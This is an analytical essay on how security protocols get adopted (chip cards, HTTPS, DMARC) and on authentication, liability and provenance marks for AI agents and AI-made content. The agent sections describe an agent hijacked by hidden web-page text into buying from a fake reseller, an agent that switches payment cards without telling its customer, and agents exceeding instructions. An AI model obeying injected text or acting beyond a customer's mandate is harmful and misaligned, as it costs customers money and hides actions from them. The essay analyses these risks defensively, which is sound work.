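Suppose that none of the ten shops' customers has a chip card, and issuers won't pay for chips until shops can read them. No shop would gain by upgrading, so none does. If issuers and shops moved at once, the six shops with the lowest upgrade costs would spend a total of $1,050 a year and prevent $1,800 of fraud.

Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, called this a bootstrapping problem, in which nobody adopts a technology even though a group of users would gain if they all did. In their model, each user compares her own cost with a benefit that depends on who else has adopted. This is more general than multiplying the benefit by the share of users who have adopted, because some counterparties matter more than others. For example, a corner shop gains more from chips in its regulars' cards than in tourists'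 cards.

Adoption of authentication is especially hard to start. In their example, Bob receives an unsigned email that seems to come from Alice. The message is a forgery if Alice signs all her mail, but it may be genuine if she has never adopted signatures. Bob usually can't find out which, so he must either accept forgeries or throw away real mail. While few people sign, throwing away unsigned mail does him far more harm than the forgeries do, so he accepts everything and the signatures protect nobody. An American card issuer has a similar problem when a chip fails and the terminal reads the magnetic stripe instead, since the card may be worn out or counterfeit.

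The magnetic-stripe fallback also gives the last few laggards disproportionate influence, because a thief with a copied stripe needs to find only one terminal that still accepts swipes. Anderson and Moore described a similar problem in a besieged city, where each family guards a stretch of the wall and the city is only as safe as the laziest family's stretch.

### Six ways to start

Ozment and Schechter listed six ways out of the problem:

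- Order everyone to adopt the technology and penalise those who don't, as Europe did with strong customer authentication.
- Order only some users to adopt it, enough to make it worthwhile for the rest.
- Attach something that early adopters want. 3-D Secure did this by relieving merchants of fraud losses.
- Design the technology so that one organisation can benefit from it alone. Companies first bought fax machines to connect their own offices.
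- Persuade a group to move together, as the four American card networks did when they chose the same month.
- Make adoption cheaper. Mail Check, a British government service, handles the reports that email authentication produces. Many people credit it with the fast adoption on gov.uk domains, according to *The Coverage Gap* (2026), because it spares each organisation the most expensive step.

The fourth way worked for SSH, a program for logging in securely to a remote computer. Staff mostly use it to log in to their employer's machines, so the employer controls both ends of the connection. Administrators already feared password theft and could order staff to switch, and the new command worked much like the old one.

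Ozment and Schechter's paper was mainly about DNSSEC, which adds signatures to the internet's directory of addresses. They hoped it would also help with email authentication, because a domain could publish a signed statement that it authenticates its mail. Sixteen years later, in June 2022, only about 6 percent of the top million domains had DNSSEC fully set up. NLnet, a foundation that funds internet projects, blames this largely on a step that operators often have to do by hand.

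### Browsers and unencrypted websites

HTTPS encrypts the connection between a browser and a website and lets the browser check that the site is the one in the address bar. The site needs a certificate from an authority that browsers trust. In 2006 a certificate cost between $20 and almost $1,000. Fewer than 300,000 existed, while .com alone had 40 million domain names. Visa and Mastercard already required online merchants to use HTTPS, but Ozment and Schechter found that this requirement had not led other sites to follow.

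Browsers could already handle HTTPS, so site owners weren't waiting for the other side. They had little reason to pay, because the harm from an intercepted connection fell mostly on visitors. Several things then changed within four years:

- In the summer of 2014 Google's search engine began favouring HTTPS sites, according to Help Net Security's *Chrome will mark HTTP pages as “not secure”*.
- In September 2015 Let's Encrypt, run by the nonprofit Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), issued its first publicly trusted certificate. Its certificates are free, and software handles the issuing.
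- In 2016 Google announced that its Chrome browser would eventually mark all unencrypted sites as "not secure". It started with pages that collect passwords and card numbers, then added pages where people enter any data and all unencrypted pages in private browsing. In July 2018 it marked the rest.

*HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reported that encrypted pages rose from 30–45 percent of Chrome page visits in 2015 to 95–99 percent around 2020. Between the 2016 announcement and July 2018, the encrypted share of Chrome traffic on Android phones rose from 42 to 76 percent, and the number of the top 100 websites using HTTPS by default rose from 37 to 83, according to Google's *A milestone for Chrome security*.

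The final mark came too late to have caused most of that rise. When Google (2018) announced the July date in February, 81 of the top 100 sites had already switched. They may have acted on the 2016 announcement or on the early marks, which appeared on login pages first. Free certificates from Let's Encrypt are a strong rival explanation. ISRG (2025) reported that the worldwide share of encrypted connections in the Firefox browser rose from below 30 percent to around 80 percent in about five years. Aas (2025), in *A Note from our Executive Director*, said the group had played a leading role but did not claim all the credit. The marks put pressure on sites that hadn't switched, while Let's Encrypt made switching cheaper, and we can't separate the two effects using these figures.

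Progress on encryption stalled after 2020. Much of the remaining unencrypted traffic goes to private addresses, such as home routers, which can't easily get trusted certificates. Some large companies also still used unencrypted links that they could have replaced easily. Thompson and colleagues wrote that many of them had simply not given the change attention. The rule of thumb doesn't account for attention, which may be part of what a deadline adds.

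In October 2026 Chrome began asking all users for permission before connecting to a public site without HTTPS. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) explains that a small mark in the address bar can go unnoticed and appears only after the connection has exposed the visitor's data. In a trial, the median user saw fewer than one permission request a week. In 2015, when more than half of page visits were unencrypted, these requests would have interrupted people constantly. It is practical for a browser to warn about the old method only when few legitimate sites still use it. Users can still click through the permission request or turn it off.

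Google gave site owners 102 days' notice of its next change, compared with the four years American shops had. *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (Google, 2026), published on 3 December, announced that Chrome intends to stop trusting certificate authorities that sign with one type of key on 15 March 2027. Visitors to the affected sites will then see a full-page warning. Site owners need only a replacement certificate, though nobody yet knows how many will be late.

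### Gmail, Yahoo and bulk email

Anyone can put any address in the "From" line of an email. Three standards help receivers handle forged addresses. SPF lists the servers that may send a domain's mail, DKIM adds a signature, and DMARC lets the domain's owner publish a policy for mail that fails these checks. The owner can ask receivers to refuse that mail ("reject"), treat it as suspicious ("quarantine"), or take no action ("none").

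APNIC's *The D(M)ARC side of the email reporting system* (2024) reported that fewer than 6 percent of 280.3 million active domains had published a DMARC record. That share had grown by about 30 percent in a year.

In October 2023 Google announced that anyone sending more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses would have to authenticate them by February 2024. Yahoo backed the change. *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023) reported that a looser rule the year before had cut the unauthenticated messages reaching Gmail users by 75 percent. Forged mail had mainly harmed the people who received it, but the new rule gave senders a reason to authenticate, since a retailer that didn't authenticate its newsletters risked losing sales.

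Google enforced the rule gradually. According to its *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, it stepped up enforcement in November 2025 with temporary and permanent rejections. Microsoft introduced a similar rule for Outlook.com, with the same threshold, in May 2025.

Google counted 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a fall of 65 percent, according to Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*. If both figures describe the same mail, roughly 140 billion such messages still arrived. Red Sift's *2.3 million organizations embrace DMARC compliance* reported that 2.32 million more organisations adopted DMARC between February and mid-December 2024, more than twice the pace of the same months in 2023. In EasyDMARC's *2026 DMARC Adoption & Enforcement Report*, the share of the top 1.8 million domains with a valid DMARC record rose from 29.1 percent in 2023 to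 52.1 percent in early 2026. All three companies sell email authentication services and so have an interest in reporting progress, but their figures agree that authentication increased. The 2024 jump is better evidence of a gatekeeper's effect than the web figures are, because it coincided with the date of the gatekeeper's requirement and no free substitute appeared that year.

The rule had less effect on how strict the policies were. Google accepts a DMARC policy of "none", and many senders stopped there. Domains with "none" made up 29.2 points of the 52.1 percent in EasyDMARC's count. Berezin, in an analysis on the RIPE Labs site, found that only 46.9 percent of domains with a record enforced it fully, and that this share had fallen by 0.44 points in 30 days. The most common record, identical on 58,064 domains, contained only the standard's name and the policy "none". Counting records alone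 would make email look much safer than it is, as installation figures did for Korean banking.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Who decided | Who paid for the upgrade | What forced the date | Did fallback stay open? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US chip cards | Card networks | Merchants about three-quarters, issuers the rest | Liability shift, October 2015 | Yes, the stripe |
| Korean certificates | Government | Banks, and customers through extra software | Legal duty, 2002 | No, for most online banking |
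| Removing Korean plugins | Each bank, after the duty ended in 2015 | Banks would have to rebuild their sites | Nothing, except for ActiveX | Yes, most banks still require the programs |
| 3-D Secure | Card networks, then each merchant | Issuers, and merchants through lost sales | Nothing | Yes, the ordinary checkout |
| Europe's strong authentication | EU lawmakers and regulators | Payment firms and shops | Legal duty, September 2019, with later enforcement | Partly, through exemptions |
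| Britain's refund duty | Payment Systems Regulator | Payment firms | Legal duty, October 2024 | Partly, for payments outside the duty |
| Web encryption | Browser makers, chiefly Google | Site owners, with free certificates from a nonprofit | "Not secure" marks, completed July 2018 | Yes, now behind a warning |
| Bulk email | Google and Yahoo, then Microsoft | Senders | Gmail's rule, February 2024 | Yes, through the policy "none" |

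The private bodies that set effective deadlines controlled something that others needed. Shops need the card networks' permission to take cards, websites need browsers to display them without a warning, and newsletter senders need email providers to deliver to the inbox. These gatekeepers also paid little of the cost. That makes it easy for them to set a deadline, but it also creates a risk that the deadline will suit them better than everyone else, as the Florida retailers alleged against the card networks.

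A gatekeeper also needs a motive to push for a change. Google benefits when Gmail users see less spam and Chrome users run into fewer attacks. The American card networks didn't bear counterfeit losses directly, which may be one reason they went more than a decade without setting a deadline for chip cards. Microsoft was the gatekeeper for ActiveX, but it had no stake in whether Korean banks kept their security programs in another form.

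Only the Korean government largely ended the use of old authentication methods at the start, and it locked customers into a technology that later became dangerous. The other rules let people keep using the old methods, which made the deadlines easier to meet but also let attackers keep exploiting those methods.

### Too many causes, too few cases

At least four things might have driven each of the table's eight transitions: a change in who bears the loss, a fall in price, a deadline and a publicised attack. These can combine in 16 ways, so most combinations never occur in the table, and those that do tend to involve several causes at once. Free certificates and browser marks arrived in the same few years. The American deadline came less than two years after the Target breach. In Korea, a reported keylogger theft in 2005 came shortly before the duty to install security programs, and the attack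 may well have mattered more than anything else there.

The selection of cases is also lopsided because people write histories of upgrades that happened or caused a scandal, and few write about protocols that nobody adopted. DNSSEC is one little-used protocol for which there is an adoption figure. Its low adoption fits the rule of thumb, but it fits several other explanations equally well, including inconvenience.

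The rule was formulated after the events, and its terms could easily be adjusted to fit them because nobody measured most of those terms at the time. Comparisons within a single case test it better. American merchants in most trades faced the same date, and their fraud losses only roughly predicted which trades moved first. Differences in cost may explain why grocers were ahead of department stores, but checking that would require cost data for each type of merchant, and Hayashi and colleagues measured only the losses.

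## How soon will AI agents have to prove whom they act for?

Gmail could make bulk senders authenticate their mail because it could count each sender's messages and reject the ones that failed. An online shop has a harder job with AI agents. A visitor that arrives from a cloud company's servers, opens forty pages in three seconds and tries to pay by card may be a customer's shopping agent or a criminal's program testing stolen card numbers.

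Fraud checks usually rely on the buyer's device, location and typing rhythm, and an agent provides very little of this information. American Banker's *Banks need to be at the table*, an opinion article, pointed out that an agent's traffic can look just like a bot attack. It cited Visa figures showing that transactions started by malicious bots rose 25 percent over six months in 2025, and 40 percent in the United States. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier*, a law firm's briefing from 2025, expected merchants to use their existing fraud controls to block agents until there was an accepted proof that the customer had authorised the purchase.

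### One purchase, step by step

Take the customer who asks an agent to book a train ticket for at most $60. None of the current schemes covers her whole purchase, but between them they would work roughly like this:

1. The company that makes the agent creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key and publishes the public one, and a card network or security firm adds the agent to a list of known agents.
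2. The customer's phone shows her the limits, she approves them with a fingerprint, and the phone signs a record of them. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) calls such records mandates and uses two, one for what she wants to buy and one for how she will pay. Both are still "open", because nobody has picked a particular ticket.
3. The card network issues a token, a stand-in for her card number that only this agent can use. The agent never handles the real number.
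4. The agent asks the railway's website for tickets and signs the request. The signature covers the site's address and the time, so a thief who copies the request can't reuse it on another site or next week. The railway checks the signature against the public key.
5. The railway offers a seat for $52. The mandates now "close", which means that they name this ticket and this price. If the customer is watching, she approves them herself. If she is asleep, the agent closes them within the limits she signed.
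6. The railway checks the closed mandates against the order and sends the token to its acquirer. The issuer confirms that the token belongs to this agent and that $52 is within the limit, and approves the payment.

Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that writes login standards, describes the mandates as a record of consent that nobody can alter unnoticed. Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google, lets the issuer, the network and the merchant each check that record. It can also show each only the part they need, so the railway sees the journey and the issuer sees the spending limit.

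The signatures don't show that the agent chose well, or that nobody had hijacked it. Suppose hidden text on a web page persuades the agent to buy a worthless ticket from a fake reseller for $58. If the customer's mandate didn't name the railway, every signature is still valid. She loses $58 rather than everything in her account, but the checks have approved a fraud, much as Europe's strong authentication approves a payment that a criminal has talked the customer into making. A delay between instruction and purchase adds to the problem. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions* noted that intent is clear when someone taps a card, and much less clear when an agent acts on instructions from days earlier.

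### The schemes in late 2026

| Scheme | What it adds | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Signatures that let a merchant check the agent | Part of a wider Visa programme with nearly 50 live AI partners |
| Mastercard's Agent Pay | Card tokens tied to one agent and one cardholder | Built into some payment processors' systems |
| Verifiable Intent (Mastercard and Google) | Evidence of what the customer allowed | Handed to the FIDO Alliance to become a standard |
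| AP2 (Google) | The mandates | Also handed to the FIDO Alliance |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol (OpenAI and Stripe) | A checkout that gives the agent only the payment details it needs | In use inside ChatGPT within months of its announcement |
| Web Bot Auth (Cloudflare) | Signed web requests from any automated visitor, paying or not | Uses a signing method that the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2024 |
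| Intent Services (EMVCo) | A shared register of what customers have allowed | Draft for comment, September 2026 |
| NIST's work on AI agents | Possibly, identity standards for agents of all kinds | Began in February 2026 |

Most of these can be used together, at least in principle. Web Bot Auth lets a shop identify which company's program is visiting, Agent Pay ties the card to the agent, and AP2 records the customer's permission. The FIDO Alliance is the most likely place for them to be combined. Shikiar, its chief executive, announced a working group on agent authentication with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI and co-chairs from Amazon, Google and Okta. People from Visa and Mastercard chair the group that will turn AP2 and Verifiable Intent into payment specifications.

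Companies are still forming new groups to set standards for AI agents. In August 2026, about two dozen firms, including the stablecoin company Rain, Visa and Mastercard, set up an alliance to standardise how agents get authorisation (Adams, 2026, *Rain, Visa, Mastercard form agentic AI standards group*). A month later, Visa and Mastercard were working with Ant International on a shared protocol for identifying agents (Adams, 2026, *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce*). In *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026), PYMNTS advised merchants not to wait for a single standard to win, because there probably won't be one.

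Kaushik worries more that the protocols define consent differently than that there are too many of them. For example, if one scheme counts the booking fee towards a customer's $60 limit and another doesn't, an agent that buys a $58 ticket with a $4 fee exceeds the limit under the first scheme but not the second. The details are also still changing. In October 2025, AP2's two records were an Intent Mandate and a Cart Mandate, but the version Kaushik describes has a Checkout Mandate and a Payment Mandate.

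Companies are competing to write a standard for AI agents before there is much to use it on, whereas the United States did not use the chip card standard for years after it was finished.

### How much do agents buy?

AI agents make very few purchases so far. Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, told investors in October that agent purchases would remain "very small" beside the rest of Visa's business over the next four quarters (Hobart-Williams, 2026, *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions*). Visa processed 281 billion transactions in its financial year and didn't disclose how many came from agents. In July, Mastercard cited research estimating that agents made 0.4 percent of the world's online purchases by number and 0.2 percent by value. If both figures are right, the average agent purchase is about half the size of the average online purchase.

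Surveys suggest much more interest than the purchase figures do. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) cites PYMNTS's own research, in which 56 percent of consumers would let an agent search and compare products and 37 percent would let it authorise a payment. *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* is by Suresh, who runs work on agent purchases at the payment processor Worldpay. It reports that Worldpay found 45 percent ready to let an agent complete a purchase, but 95 percent had at least one concern. People can say yes to a survey without handing a card to an agent, so the purchase figures are a better guide to what merchants will see next year.

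The number of partners is also a poor measure of use. Visa has nearly 50 partners and expects to double that number in the coming months, but the number measures how many companies can send agents to buy things, just as the number of chip cards in 2016 measured how many Americans could have used a chip.

### Who pays when the agent goes wrong?

Agents upset the usual chargeback process because the customer authorised something, though perhaps not this.

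| What happened | Who probably pays now |
|---|---|
| A thief's program uses a stolen card number, and no agent authenticates | Usually the merchant, by chargeback |
| A thief makes a purchase through an agent that authenticates correctly | Usually the issuer |
| The customer's own agent misunderstands her and buys the wrong ticket | Nobody has settled it |
| Hidden text on a web page hijacks her agent | Nobody has settled it |

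The second row follows the networks' existing rules for authenticated payments made with tokens, according to Suresh, who wrote in 2026 that "no liability shift exists yet" for agents. A dispute over the wrong ticket is harder to settle. If the merchant has no signed record of what the customer asked for, Suresh thinks the outcome is hard to predict, though issuers tend to side with their cardholders. Some customers will also blame the agent for purchases they regret. A signed mandate would protect the merchant from them by showing that they asked for that ticket at that price.

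Under American debit card rules, customers may have to pay for their AI agents' mistakes. Regulation E limits a customer's losses, but makes an exception for spending by people she has given her card to. If she lends the card to a nephew to buy milk and he buys a television, she may have to pay for the television. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from a retail banking trade group, warned that the same exception could apply to agents. The group's members would gain from that reading, but the paper presents it as a gap in consumer protection, and the rule's wording does seem to allow it. It is unclear whether software counts as someone she has given the card to. In 2025, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine wrote that American courts had not yet applied ordinary agency law to autonomous AI systems.

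A hijacked agent fits the exception less well. The customer willingly gave it her payment details, but it made the purchase on a thief's instructions. A court could call the purchase unauthorised, or it could decide that she accepted the risk by choosing the agent.

Credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for disputing an agent's purchase, as a panel discussed in November 2026 at the annual conference of The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks. An agent that switches from one card to the other to earn a discount could therefore change its customer's rights without telling her. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) also reported that a New York enforcement attorney wanted AI providers to bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions.

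### American Express's promise

American Express has gone furthest. In April 2026, when Fortune (2026) described agent shopping as having "relatively limited adoption", the company announced that it would protect eligible customers from charges caused by errors AI agents make when buying for them. The agent must be registered and must send the company the customer's authenticated intent. American Express said the protection would come "in the future", on terms it had yet to publish, and it was still developing the registration service.

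So the promise may cover few purchases at the start. It is still the clearest offer to pay for an agent's honest mistakes, which the general rules don't cover, and it gives agent makers a reason to register. It doesn't specify what happens to the merchant, so if American Express refunds the customer for a non-refundable ticket, it could absorb the $52 or try to recover it from the railway.

American Express could move early because it is often the issuer, the acquirer and the network for the same payment. It can see both ends of a purchase and decide who pays without negotiating with thousands of banks, whereas Visa and Mastercard would have to write a rule for all of their member banks.

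They don't seem to have written one since Worldpay's article. On 19 November, the panel was still arguing about who should pay. Four days later, Bacudo (2026) reported in *Asia payments group launches AI commerce working group* that an industry association had begun a 12-month programme on agent payments in Singapore, India, Vietnam, Japan, Australia and Korea, where rules on liability and trust were diverging. The programme will produce policy recommendations, which governments and networks don't have to follow.

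### What EMVCo has produced

*EMVCo Focuses on How Global Specifications May Enable Agentic Payments* (Crowdfund Insider, 2025) shows that EMVCo, the body that maintains the chip-card standard, was publicly discussing payments by AI agents by November 2025. EMVCo set up a task force and published a draft framework on 1 September 2026, with comments due by the end of that month (EMVCo, 2026). Ten months from public discussion to a draft is fast for a standards body.

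The draft covers permissions that last beyond a single purchase. Suppose a customer lets her agent spend $200 a month on groceries. The agent spends $150 at one shop and then tries to spend $100 at another. Each purchase is under $200, so each shop sees a valid permission, but the two purchases together exceed the limit. EMVCo's "Intent Services" would let the shops, issuers and networks consult a shared record of what she allowed and how much of it the agent had used, so the second shop would learn that $50 was left.

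The draft doesn't specify who pays for a mistake, and each card network, not EMVCo, writes its own liability rules. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments*, adopting Intent Services is voluntary. EMVCo says it may later consider a way to identify agents and a marker for payments made by agents. The marker matters most for liability, because a network can't apply a special rule to agent purchases unless it can distinguish them from other purchases.

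### Who has a reason to upgrade?

The rule of thumb compares a party's share of the loss with the cost of upgrading, and it gives very different results for issuers, merchants and agent makers.

Issuers already have much of the technology they need to identify agents. Tokens carried nearly 60 percent of Visa's online transactions worldwide by mid-2026, according to Visa's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), and in January the payments technology company FIS launched a service that gives banks information about the agent when they decide whether to approve a payment. But authentication can cost issuers money. An issuer can usually charge the merchant for fraud on a stolen card number if the payment wasn't authenticated, but it usually bears the loss itself if the agent authenticated correctly, as it did under 3-D Secure. Issuers therefore have good reason to require the signed mandate as well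 as the agent's identity, and to decline payments that lack it.

Merchants lose too little to agent fraud to care much about it. Imagine a shop with $1 million a year in online sales. At today's 0.2 percent share of sales, agents would account for $2,000 of that, and even if 1 percent of it were fraud, the shop would lose $20 a year. Suppose checking agents costs the shop $1,000 a year in software and staff time. A better reason to pay for checks is to keep the sales it would lose by blocking agents. If the shop keeps 20 cents of each dollar as profit, $2,000 of agent sales is worth $400. Counting both that profit and the avoided fraud, the checks would pay for themselves once agents reached about 0.48 percent of sales, or roughly 2.4 times today's share. If half the customers whose agents were blocked would have bought the goods themselves, the threshold rises to about 0.9 percent.

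For a shop with $100,000 in sales and the same costs, the thresholds are ten times as high. For one with $100 million, the check is already worth buying, even if it costs twenty times as much. Many small shops won't have to make this calculation, because they rent their checkout from companies such as Shopify or use a processor such as Stripe. Shopify and Stripe both take part in Visa's programme, and such companies can add the check once for all their merchants. The difficult cases are medium-sized merchants that run their own checkout, such as a regional furniture chain or a railway with an old booking system.

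Agent makers currently bear almost none of the losses, so the rule alone gives them no reason to act. But they want access to shops, since a shopping agent is useless if shops block it, and signing requests costs a software company little. If the New York attorney's view became law, they would also have a direct reason to prevent mistakes. If an AI company's agents made ten million purchases a year at an average of $50, and half a percent of that $500 million went wrong, the company would owe $2.5 million.

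### Agents that browse like people

A shop can't refuse unsigned visitors the way Gmail refuses unsigned bulk mail, because human shoppers' visits are unsigned too. An agent can therefore use the shop's website through an ordinary browser and type in the customer's card number. If the shop's bot detector doesn't catch it, the purchase looks as if the customer made it herself.

An agent that doesn't authenticate itself can fall back on browsing a shop's website as a person would. This fallback will be harder to close than the magnetic stripe on bank cards, because shops can't stop making web pages that people can use. It is also convenient, since it works at every shop, including those that have never heard of AP2. Criminals will use it too, because they won't register their programs with anyone.

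Such an agent is easier to stop at payment than at the shop's front page. In Europe the customer's bank often has to ask her to approve an online payment, so a browsing agent would have to stop and wait for her. This removes much of the fallback, but it also hinders authenticated agents. Suresh complains that the European rules, as written, can block an agent's purchase entirely. American shops have no such legal duty, so the fallback should last longest in the United States.

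Pressure on unsigned automated traffic could still grow. If most honest agents sign their requests, a larger share of the unsigned traffic will come from criminals, and shops will lose less legitimate business by blocking what they detect. Similarly, Chrome's warnings about unencrypted sites became practical once encryption had become common.

### What banks did about customers' computers

One argument from banking history is that companies will end up securing agents they don't own. Banks have spent two decades putting security on computers that belong to their customers. In 2005, guidance from American regulators pushed banks to strengthen their logins. Criminals then wrote programs that changed payments inside the customer's own browser, and some American courts made banks cover business customers' losses when the banks' security had fallen short. Banks went on to protect their phone apps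 from tampering, check typing rhythm and tie logins to particular devices. Each time, the pressure came from some mixture of losses, regulators and courts. An agent also acts for the customer, and she can't secure it herself, so on this argument liability will eventually bring controls to agents too.

The same history suggests keeping controls outside the software they check. Once criminals could take over a browser, a check inside it gave little protection. German banks offered chipTAN, in which a separate device shows the customer the payee and the amount before she approves the payment. Similarly, a customer could confirm an agent's large or unusual purchases on a screen the agent can't control.

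The argument is persuasive about the direction of change but weak on its timing. Banks acted once they were made liable for losses, and nobody has yet assigned liability for agents' mistakes. Korea is also an awkward example, because spies used the banks' programs there to break into computers. Unlike home computers, agents often run on servers belonging to the company that makes them, so a regulator could make that company bear the loss without involving the bank or the customer's device.

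### Can the card networks settle it?

Visa's chief executive, McInerney, thinks the card networks have set standards for a new kind of commerce before. In PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says Company Now a Payments ‘Hyperscaler’*, he says of the first wave of online shopping, "we set the standards". The Consumer Bankers Association also argued for private rules. Card networks voluntarily promise cardholders more protection than the law requires, paid for out of merchants' fees, and the association suggested similar rules for everyone in agent payments, including software developers. It thought new laws unlikely in the short term and perhaps unnecessary. PYMNTS's *AI Standards Push Can Borrow From the Payments Playbook* (2026) extends the comparison with payments to AI safety standards generally, arguing that they become useful once someone turns broad aims into technical requirements, common tests and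 evidence.

The American Banker article gives a different account of early online shopping, in which the industry hurried to accept card payments, left fraud prevention for later, and paid billions as a result over many years. Both accounts are accurate but incomplete. Visa did set the standards and says it benefited significantly, while merchants bore most of the fraud losses.

The card networks' rules also cover less this time. They apply to an AI company only if it wants tokens, and an agent that types in a card number doesn't need one. Some AI and cryptocurrency companies are building ways to pay without cards. An agent told to find the lowest price might choose one of those, and the Consumer Bankers Association warned that the agent's customer could lose protections she takes for granted.

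Private rules also have a fairness problem. PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026) reported that the networks are working out their agent rules on payments between businesses. This makes commercial sense because Visa expects automatic invoice payments to be among the first real uses. But purchasing departments have contracts, accountants and lawyers, and rules that suit them could later reach shoppers without those resources. Regulation E protects only consumers' accounts. The chairs of FIDO's working groups come from technology, payment and retail companies, and none represents consumers. Florida's retailers made a similar complaint about the chip-card shift.

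### A forecast

Agent authentication will probably arrive quickly where a few large companies control both ends, and slowly elsewhere. The dates below are judgements, not calculations.

By the end of 2027, most purchases made through the largest AI companies' own checkouts should carry a token tied to the agent. The card networks already issue such tokens, and the AI companies need them so that merchants don't block their agents. Business invoice payments should make the same change at about the same time. American Express, the big processors and the large online retailers will also adopt the tokens early.

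There is perhaps a two-in-three chance that by the end of 2028 Visa or Mastercard will announce a liability rule that covers agents' mistakes as well as fraud. EMVCo has yet to start on the marker for agent purchases, but the networks could act before it is ready by using their own tokens to identify most of those purchases. American shops got four years' notice of the shift to chip cards because they had to buy terminals. One to two years should be enough here, since most of the work is software.

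Authentication will be slowest to reach merchants with old checkouts, payments outside the card networks, and agents that people run on their own computers with freely available models. Those agents may have no company to register them or pay for their errors. Few US shops will refuse all unauthenticated agents before 2030, mainly because shops can't reliably recognise such agents.

The volume of agent shopping could change all these dates. Its share of online spending must grow 25-fold to rise from 0.2 percent to 5 percent. If the share doubles every year, it will reach 5 percent in early 2031, and if it triples, in the middle of 2029. Until then, losses will be small for most merchants, and medium-sized merchants will be right to wait.

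A law or court decision that made AI companies bear the losses would speed up the adoption of agent authentication more than a publicised hijacking would, judging by how little the Target breach did to speed up the adoption of chip cards. A ruling that customers authorised whatever their agents bought would slow it down, because the losses would fall on customers, who can do least to improve the agents, and the companies that could improve them would save nothing by doing so.

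## Will marks of origin on AI-made content spread the same way?

When an AI agent buys the wrong train ticket, the customer sees the missing $52 and can ask her bank to recover it. Losses from a faked picture are harder to recover. Suppose someone posts an AI-generated picture of rats in a restaurant's kitchen, and the restaurant loses $20,000 of bookings. The restaurant has no contract with the company that runs the generator, the platform that carried the picture or the people who believed it.

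Marks of origin could have warned those people. Companies mark content mainly by attaching a signed record to the file or hiding a watermark in the content itself.

### A signed record

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body that builds on earlier projects by Adobe, the BBC and Microsoft, publishes the main standard for signed records. It calls them Content Credentials. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the parts, which fit together like this:

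1. When a camera takes a picture or a generator makes one, the software writes a list of statements, called a manifest. The manifest might record the tool, the time and the fact that AI made the picture.
2. The software calculates a hash, a short code that depends on the picture's data, and adds it to the manifest. If anyone changes the picture, the hash no longer matches.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key and attaches a certificate that identifies the signer, usually the company behind the camera or generator.
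4. If someone crops the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program adds its own signed manifest and keeps the earlier one.
5. The viewer's software recalculates the hash, checks the signature and checks that it trusts whoever issued the certificate. It can then show an icon that opens the record.

The signature may not protect the whole file. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) criticizes the standard for letting signers leave part of a file out of the hash, because someone could then change ordinary metadata in that part without breaking the signature. In 2025, a flaw in Nikon's Z6 III also let people combine a false image with authentic photographs and still get a valid signature, according to Wikiwand's *Content Credentials*, and Nikon revoked the certificates.

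Someone who wants to deceive people rarely needs to forge a record of origin, though, because a screenshot creates a new file without one. Many platforms also discard the record when they compress an upload. *Durable Content Credentials*, a guide from the software vendor SoftwareSeni, says these platforms automatically strip all metadata, not just marks of origin.

### A watermark

An image generator can shift a picture's pixels by amounts too small to see, in a pattern that its maker's detector checks for. In one simple scheme for text, a secret key divides a language model's vocabulary into two halves, green and red, and the model slightly favours green words. Ordinary writing should be about half green.

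Suppose a watermarked article of 200 words has 130 that the watermark's key marks as green. Someone writing without the key would use about 100, give or take 7 (√(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 7.1), and would reach 130 less than once in 50,000 articles, so the detector reports a watermark. A 50-word note with nearly the same proportion would have 33 green words, but that happens by chance about once in 60 notes, so it is weak evidence for accusing anyone of using AI.

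Editing weakens the evidence too. If someone replaces half the words in the long article without knowing the key, about 115 of the 200 will be green. About one in 50 unwatermarked articles of that length would have as many by chance, so a detector that flagged the edited article would also wrongly flag the work of many innocent writers. Platforms need very low error rates because they check so many files. With one false alarm per million, a platform that checked 100 million genuine photographs a day would wrongly label 100 of them.

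Image watermarks have similar limits. EBU (2026), a guide from the European Broadcasting Union, reports that the detector for SynthID, Google's watermark, failed on a photograph of a screen showing a Google-made image. In July Reuters found that Meta's detector missed some of Meta's own images after cropping. Still, a watermark can survive changes that destroy a signed record. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) recommends combining the two, using the watermark to find a copy of the full record stored elsewhere.

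### What generators, cameras and platforms do in 2026

The largest AI companies now mark much of what their tools produce, though not in the same way.

| Company | Metadata | Watermark | Public detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | C2PA | SynthID | Images, audio and video |
| OpenAI | C2PA | SynthID, under an agreement with Google | Images and audio |
| Meta | An older press-industry field, as of March | Content Seal | Images, audio and video |
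| TikTok and its sister apps | C2PA | Their own | Images and video, in preview |

IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* (2026), from the press industry's standards body, found that Instagram recognised some Meta AI images that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube didn't, because those platforms weren't reading the metadata field Meta used. Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee.

In October 2023, Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera to sign its pictures. Sony announced a verification system for press photographers and news editors in June 2025. Apple was engaging with these efforts by October 2026, according to PetaPixel's *Apple, Content Authenticity, and the War to Prove What’s Real* (2026).

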